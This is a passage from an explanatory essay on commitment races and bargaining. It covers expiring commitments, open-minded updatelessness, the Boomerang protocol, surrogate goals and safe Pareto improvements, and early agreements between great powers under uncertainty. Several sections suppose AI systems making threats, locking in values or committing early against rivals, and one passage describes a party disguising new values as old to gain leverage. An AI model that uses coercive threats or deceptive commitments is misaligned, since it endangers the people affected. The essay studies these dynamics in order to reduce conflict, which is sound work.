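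A rival's fixed values can resemble either the robot or the field. Suppose a power insists on 60% of a resource because its religion has required a certain project for a thousand years. Nobody adopted the religion to gain leverage in these talks, so refusing would not have prevented the demand. If 40% is better than no deal, the waiting party should usually accept. If the power instead adopted its project last year, after its advisers studied bargaining theory, yielding would reward the tactic and encourage others to copy it.

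The difference gives a power that wants leverage a reason to make its new values look old. In the comments on *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, one reader argues that this deception would eventually stop working. If many parties had secretly made themselves immovable to win concessions, others would learn to suspect every immovable party and would refuse more often. A power with sincere values would then be refused along with its imitators, and it could not avoid this by asking for less if its project really needed the full 60%.

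## Are there better early commitments than a unilateral, permanent one?

A party can sometimes win the same concessions with a commitment it can later undo, which leaves it much more room to reflect. But a rival may wait until the commitment ends.

In the opening case, one power demanded 6,000 of 10,000 units and left its rival with 4,000. Suppose the clause protecting its project expires after a set number of years, and the two powers then split the resources evenly. The rival can accept 4,000 units now or wait for 5,000. If delay reduces the value of a deal by 10% a year, waiting is worthwhile only if the clause lasts two years or less. At 2% a year the limit is 11 years, and at 0.1% it is about 220 years. A clause lasting a few years would therefore give as much leverage over an impatient rival as a permanent one, and the citizens could reconsider what their 6,000 units were for once it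 expired. The clause would have to last for generations to keep a very patient rival from waiting.

An expiry date is one way to avoid a permanent commitment. Researchers have proposed others, which differ in how much leverage they keep, how much reflection they allow and how they change the risk of breakdown.

### Revising a commitment after thinking of something new

A party that commits early may later think of a possibility it had not considered. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin ask what it should do then. They worry that a commitment race could push early AI systems into becoming updateless before they have thought of everything that matters. For example, such a system might never have considered that a rival could have a different idea of fairness.

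In their example, Alice plays Chicken against a rival who can predict her perfectly and who moves first. She loses nothing if the rival swerves and she drives on, 1 if she swerves, and 10 if they crash. Alice assumes the rival will swerve after predicting that she will drive on no matter what, so she adopts that policy and expects to lose nothing. But the rival drives straight at her, and Alice realizes only then that some rivals drive on whatever they predict.

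A closed-minded agent ignores this discovery and keeps going. An open-minded agent estimates the probability it should have assigned to such rivals at the start, had it thought of them, and follows the policy that would have been best given that probability. At 20%, always driving on loses 2 on average and swerving when the rival drives on loses 1, so Alice swerves. At 5%, always driving on loses only 0.5 on average, so she keeps going even though the rival is heading toward her. She corrects a gap in her original thinking, but she doesn't give way merely because her rival has moved first.

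If an ordinary rival predicts that thinking of stubborn rivals will make Alice swerve, it can drive on to make her think of them. She then loses 1 to a rival that would otherwise have swerved. Critics object that a commitment loses its value if it can be revoked in any way, since the driver who wins at Chicken is the one who cannot turn back.

Macé and colleagues accept that an open-minded agent can be exploited, but they think never revising a policy is worse. If 20% of rivals are stubborn, an agent that never revises its policy loses twice as much on average as one that does. Alice would also have chosen to swerve if she had thought of stubborn rivals from the beginning, so discovering them later leaves her no worse off than if she had known all the possibilities at the start.

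Kokotajlo doubts that this solves the problem of commitment races. If agents revise their starting assumptions when they meet something unexpected, a rival can adopt an outlandish strategy to make them take it seriously and yield. Rivals would then race to influence each other's assumptions. Kokotajlo also points out that agents learn by reasoning as well as by observation. An agent that resolves not to let observations change its policy may still have to work out its hypotheses gradually, and so feel pressure to commit before it has reasoned further. Kokotajlo still thinks open-mindedness might help somewhat, because a rival cannot surprise an agent that has already considered its strategy.

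*A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* also supports revising commitments, but because agents are still working out which starting beliefs they endorse. In its variant of the coin-toss example, the stranger comes back every week and asks for another $100 because of the same toss. An agent that keeps its original belief of 50% pays every week forever. That makes sense only if the agent trusts its original belief, and many of a young agent's starting beliefs may be nonsense.

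The essay also describes a hypothetical case in which designers want to give an AI system human beliefs but cannot decide between two descriptions of them. If a policy based on an even mixture of the two would be catastrophic according to the correct description, the designers would want the system to find out which is correct and discard the other. According to the essay, people are in the same position as the system because they do not fully know which beliefs they should start from.

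The argument seems to apply equally well to unreflected values, since a party that commits early doesn't know which values it would endorse after reflection either. But Macé and colleagues leave open whether agents should be open-minded about values. They also suggest that an agent might choose to become closed-minded because it fears acquiring preferences it doesn't now endorse, or because a rival may find a fixed policy easier to predict, which makes the policy a more effective commitment. A party that wants to commit to its values for leverage is likely to have both reasons.

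### Commitments that take effect after a delay

A protocol called Boomerang would instead give every party a chance to withdraw before its commitment becomes binding. Parties would register their commitments on a shared platform, such as a blockchain or a powerful international body, that records when each one was registered. Each commitment would become binding only after a fixed period. A party that registered later could make its final decision depend on the earlier party's, but not vice versa.

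Suppose the period is one minute. After one second, Alice commits to driving on. Bob does the same a second later, before he hears about her commitment. In ordinary Chicken they would crash. Here, Bob has almost a minute to notice the conflict, and he decides to withdraw his commitment unless Alice withdraws hers. Alice keeps her commitment, so Bob swerves.

Both submit these decisions sealed and reveal them only after the period ends. If they could reveal them sooner, each would hurry to prove that it would not withdraw. To discourage this, the protocol lets anyone who learns of a decision early cancel the commitment.

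The delay also gives the parties time to find a better deal. If Alice would gain 10 by winning and Bob would lose 20 by swerving, Bob might offer to admit defeat publicly and pay her 1 if they both stop. Alice would then get 11 and Bob would lose only 1. An extra rule lets Alice withdraw on condition that Bob's offer becomes binding.

Boomerang makes breakdown less likely, but it leaves most of the leverage with whoever commits first, so parties still have a reason to rush. It also limits reflection, because a party that changes its mind can withdraw its commitment but can't improve it without registering a new one and losing its place. A power might need decades to find out whether its project is worth having, far longer than the minute it takes to notice that two demands conflict.

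The protocol may also be hard to enforce. A party could commit somewhere other than the platform, or hold firm despite committing second in order to build a reputation for ruthlessness. It could also ask a trusted agent to vouch for its sealed decision. Parties would use the platform only if commitments there were easier to make or more credible than commitments elsewhere. Two great powers have no higher authority to ensure this.

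### Making breakdown less destructive

If parties cannot avoid making incompatible demands, they may still be able to agree in advance on a less harmful outcome for when bargaining fails. Researchers call this a safe Pareto improvement, a change in how the parties bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off, and sometimes better off, whatever strategies they started with. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, the idea goes back to unpublished work by Caspar Oesterheld in 2016.

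Oesterheld's original version was the surrogate goal, an extra goal that draws threats away from what a party really cares about. Suppose an AI system wants to protect a forest, and a rival could threaten to burn it down. The system might build a successor that also strongly dislikes seeing a certain pile of stones painted blue. If the successor gives in to threats against the stones exactly as often as it would to threats against the forest, and painting is slightly easier for the rival than burning, the rival will threaten the stones. The rival wins as many concessions as before, but if the talks fail, it paints the stones instead of burning the forest.

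DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* gives an example closer to a conflict over values. Two parties, A and B, are negotiating over the values of a powerful AI system that will succeed them. A demands a 50% share of those values. B demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if A refuses. The demands add up to 130%, so B sets off the device.

Each party could instead submit a program that makes the same demand but also allows for renegotiation. If both programs allow for it and the demands conflict, both propose that the parties try to take over without using any doomsday device. The parties still fail to agree, but the failure is less destructive. If only one program allows for renegotiation, it bargains as it originally would have. Neither party has lowered its demand, so neither has given up leverage.

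B might refuse to renegotiate for fear of weakening its threat, and the parties might propose different fallbacks. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) sets out conditions under which both parties would participate anyway. It studies programs that can read each other's code before choosing an action. In one example, two AI assistants are arranging a meeting for their employers. The table lists the first employer's payoff first.

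| | Second assistant picks slot 1 | Second assistant picks slot 2 | Second assistant picks slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First assistant picks slot 1 | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| First assistant picks slot 2 | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |
| First assistant picks slot 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

If each assistant insists on its own employer's favorite slot, there is no meeting. Each assistant could list the outcomes it would accept after such a failure, and the two could then choose one on both lists. An assistant risks little by adding slot 3 to its list. The other employer gets only 1 from slot 3, no more than from giving in completely, so the other assistant has no reason to bargain harder in the hope of ending up there.

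DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, each party is willing to renegotiate at least this far. Each party therefore gets at least its payoff in the efficient outcome it likes least. An outcome is efficient if neither party can do better without the other doing worse. In the scheduling game, that payoff is 1 for each employer. The paper also shows that the parties may get no more than this.

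How much this guarantee helps depends on which deals are possible. In the version of Chicken described earlier, where each party could demand only 60 or 40 of 100 units, the worst efficient outcome gives a party 40. Two parties who clashed could therefore fall back to 40 each instead of nothing. But if they can divide the 100 units in any way, the worst efficient outcome for each party is to get nothing while its rival gets everything. The guarantee then helps only if a clash would leave the parties with less than nothing, as a war or a doomsday device would.

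The proof assumes that the parties choose their programs at the same time, can read each other's code exactly, and know each other's payoffs. They must also believe that nobody will treat them worse for being willing to renegotiate, but a party might bargain harder against everyone who uses these methods, without looking at the details of their programs. DiGiovanni reports unpublished work suggesting that the main argument may not require simultaneous choices. DiGiovanni also acknowledges that the 2024 algorithm offers the fallback even to a rival that has become more aggressive, and thinks making the offer conditional would probably fix this flaw.

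### How a safer failure can encourage larger demands

Parties who expect breakdown to be less harmful may take more risks. We can use the model from the discussion of concessions and losses to see how much this could matter. A committed party demands 0.8 of the surplus, and both parties get nothing if both commit. Suppose they add a fallback that gives each of them 0.2 after a clash, the same share that a waiting party would get by yielding. Their values remain fixed, so if a party's retained value is 0.75, its fallback share is worth only 0.15 to it. The table shows each party's expected payoff in the equilibrium where both might commit.

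| Retained value (v) | Without the fallback | With it, if they commit as often as before | With it, if they adjust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.30 |

The fallback makes each clash less harmful, but it can leave both parties worse off by making them more likely to commit. When v is 1, a party that commits can no longer do worse than one that waits, so both always commit and end up with the fallback. When v is 0.75, the chance that each party commits doubles from 33% to 67%. In both cases, the parties do worse than they would without the fallback.

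For this reason, DiGiovanni expects parties to accept a safe Pareto improvement only if it doesn't lead their rivals to demand more. The agenda describes two possible definitions of this condition. Under participation independence, a party makes the same demand whether or not its rival takes part. Under foreknowledge independence, it makes the demand it would have made if it had known beforehand that its rival would not take part. A party that always demands 60%, but would have demanded only 50% if it had expected no fallback, meets the first condition but not the second. The parties who adjust in the table make the same mistake. It is unclear which condition rivals would insist on, or how they could check it.

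Even without inflated demands, a fallback does nothing to prevent lock-in. It makes breakdown less harmful, but a party that has fixed its values still has to use whatever it gets according to them. If the fallback makes commitments more common, as it does in the table, more parties will lock in values they would later have rejected.

A safe Pareto improvement has to come early, because a crude commitment can rule it out. DiGiovanni gives the example of AI developers who forbid their system to change its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems killed everyone who could give approval, the system could never adopt a surrogate goal. The developers could avoid this by allowing surrogate goals when the system cannot consult a human. Committing early to keeping such options open has one of the smallest downsides of any early commitment, because the party gives up very little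 reflection.

### Agreeing while both sides are uncertain

Two parties can also commit early by making a binding agreement with each other. In Forethought's example, each great power faces an even chance of ending up with 10,000 units or 1 unit. If utility is the base-10 logarithm of a power's holdings, those outcomes are worth 4 and 0, so the gamble is worth 2, the same as a certain 100 units. An agreement to split equally would give each power 5,000 units, 50 times that amount.

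This opportunity shrinks as the winner becomes easier to predict. If the first power has a probability p of gaining a decisive lead, it will accept no less than 10^(4p) units, and its rival no less than 10^(4(1 − p)). The rest of the 10,000 units is the surplus that a deal creates.

| First power's chance of winning | Least it will accept | Least its rival will accept | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
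| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,689 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

If its chance of winning were above about 92%, the stronger power would refuse an even split. Once it is certain to win, it has no reason to share anything. Like insurance, a deal of this kind has to be made while the outcome is still uncertain.

Forethought proves that waiting reduces the expected surplus from a deal even when one side is already ahead. Suppose a power has an 80% chance of winning, and a deal now would create a surplus of about 8,400 units. News is about to move that chance to either 70% or 90%, with equal probability. The surplus would be about 9,350 at 70% and 6,020 at 90%, for an average of about 7,680. The stronger power may still want to hold out, because its position without a deal would improve on average, but its rival can offer it enough of the larger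 surplus from signing now to make both better off than if they waited.

The size of these gains depends on the powers' attitude to risk, which they may not yet know. But a power with even odds of winning can agree to an even split before deciding how much it values extra resources. If it turns out to care about orders of magnitude, it gains enormously, and if it turns out to value every unit equally, it loses only half a unit. A power with a 90% chance of winning has more reason to think first, because if it values every unit equally, it would lose about 4,000 units by splitting evenly.

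Early agreement doesn't remove the temptation to seek leverage. At even odds there are still 9,800 units of surplus to divide, and one power could open the talks by committing to demand 6,000. But even odds also make an equal split easier to agree on, because impartial standards of fairness would conflict only once one power had pulled ahead.

The agreement also has to hold after one power discovers that it could take everything. Sanctions and a damaged reputation would not deter a power about to become dominant. Forethought suggests that the two powers could grow at the same pace, so that neither gets far enough ahead to gain by cheating. It cites the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited defenses so that both sides would remain vulnerable to each other's nuclear weapons. The powers might also build AI systems that would punish violations even by their own makers, or jointly create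 an independent force to do so. A power that could develop a decisive technology in secret might defeat all these methods. Forethought is unsure whether such a deal could hold, but is more hopeful than not.

### Deals that depend on what reflection finds

Some early agreements could make use of reflection instead of competing with it. Forethought describes two people, Ava and Ben, who each expect to own 50 units of resources. They think there is a 10% chance that reflection will support a total view of ethics, on which each unit could do 100 times as much good. Ava cares only about doing good, while Ben values his resources equally either way.

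Ben promises Ava all 50 of his units if the total view turns out to be right, and she promises him 6 of hers if it doesn't. Ava's expected payoff rises from 545 to about 1,040, and Ben's rises from 50 to 50.4. Both bind themselves before they know the answer, but Ava does not commit to any moral view. If she had instead committed all her resources to the total view from the start, she would have been stuck with it in the 90% of cases where it was wrong.

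Deals like this give a party more resources in the cases where it would most want them, without needing to intimidate a rival. But two great powers of similar size could each at most roughly double their holdings in the case they cared about most, because each can gain only what the other has to trade.

Someone also has to decide what reflection has found, and moral questions rarely have answers everyone accepts. Forethought suggests the parties could agree in advance to put a question to a future AI model that had passed tests of fairness and rigor. They would then fix part of the method of reflection by choosing the model and wording the question, as the constitutional drafters did when they defined "rational."

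### Safeguards for parties who are not yet wise enough

Parties that agree early still decide before they have had time to reflect. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth. Most people knew little about shares and were struggling with very high inflation, so they sold their vouchers almost at once for trivial sums, and a small group of insiders became extremely rich. Forethought uses the case to show that people may sell claims on the future cheaply if they don't understand them. The mistake would be even harder to correct in an economy where people could no longer earn back their losses by working.

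One safeguard is to cap commitments at, say, 10% of anyone's future resources, so that even a completely worthless deal would lose them no more than 10%. A cap would also limit the loss for a power that fixes its values alone. If the power in the opening case received 6,000 units but could lock in the use of only 600, and the project lost a quarter of its worth, the power would lose 150 units instead of 1,500. But the cap would also reduce its leverage. The rival gave way because the project needed all 6,000 units, and it would have little reason to give way to a project limited to 600.

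A second safeguard is a clause that voids the deal if it was a mistake. Courts cancel some contracts that people signed under duress or on grossly unfair terms, but rarely just because someone used poor judgment. Forethought proposes broader grounds for deals over future resources. For example, the parties could agree that their deal will lapse if a future AI model judges that they reasoned badly when they made it.

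The model would have to distinguish a bad decision from a reasonable bet that someone happened to lose, because every loser would like to claim that the decision was bad. If a committed party could use the clause to cancel its own commitment, its rival could hold out until it did. A neutral judge who considered only the quality of the original reasoning would give the rival much less reason to wait. Schelling's house buyer faced a similar problem with the third party to his bet.

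The parties could also negotiate in stages. A first deal might cover only the resources they could use within 20 years, with a promise to negotiate again near the end of that time. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories did not know how valuable Antarctica's resources would be. Forethought thinks this may have made the treaty possible.

Committing in stages allows more reflection but gives up much of the insurance. Suppose two powers with even odds of winning a contest agree to share equally for 20 years, and by the end one of them has a 95% chance of winning. It would then insist on at least 6,310 of the 10,000 units, leaving its rival at most 3,690. Each power can foresee this, so both may spend the 20 years competing for the stronger position, and the first deal may collapse before it expires.

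The powers could avoid some of this problem by settling ownership permanently while their odds are even and applying the stages only to how each uses its share. A power doesn't need its rival's consent to change its mind about its own resources, so a shift in strength would not reopen the bargain. They could still trade later if they found, like the arborist and the baker, that they wanted different parts of what they had divided.
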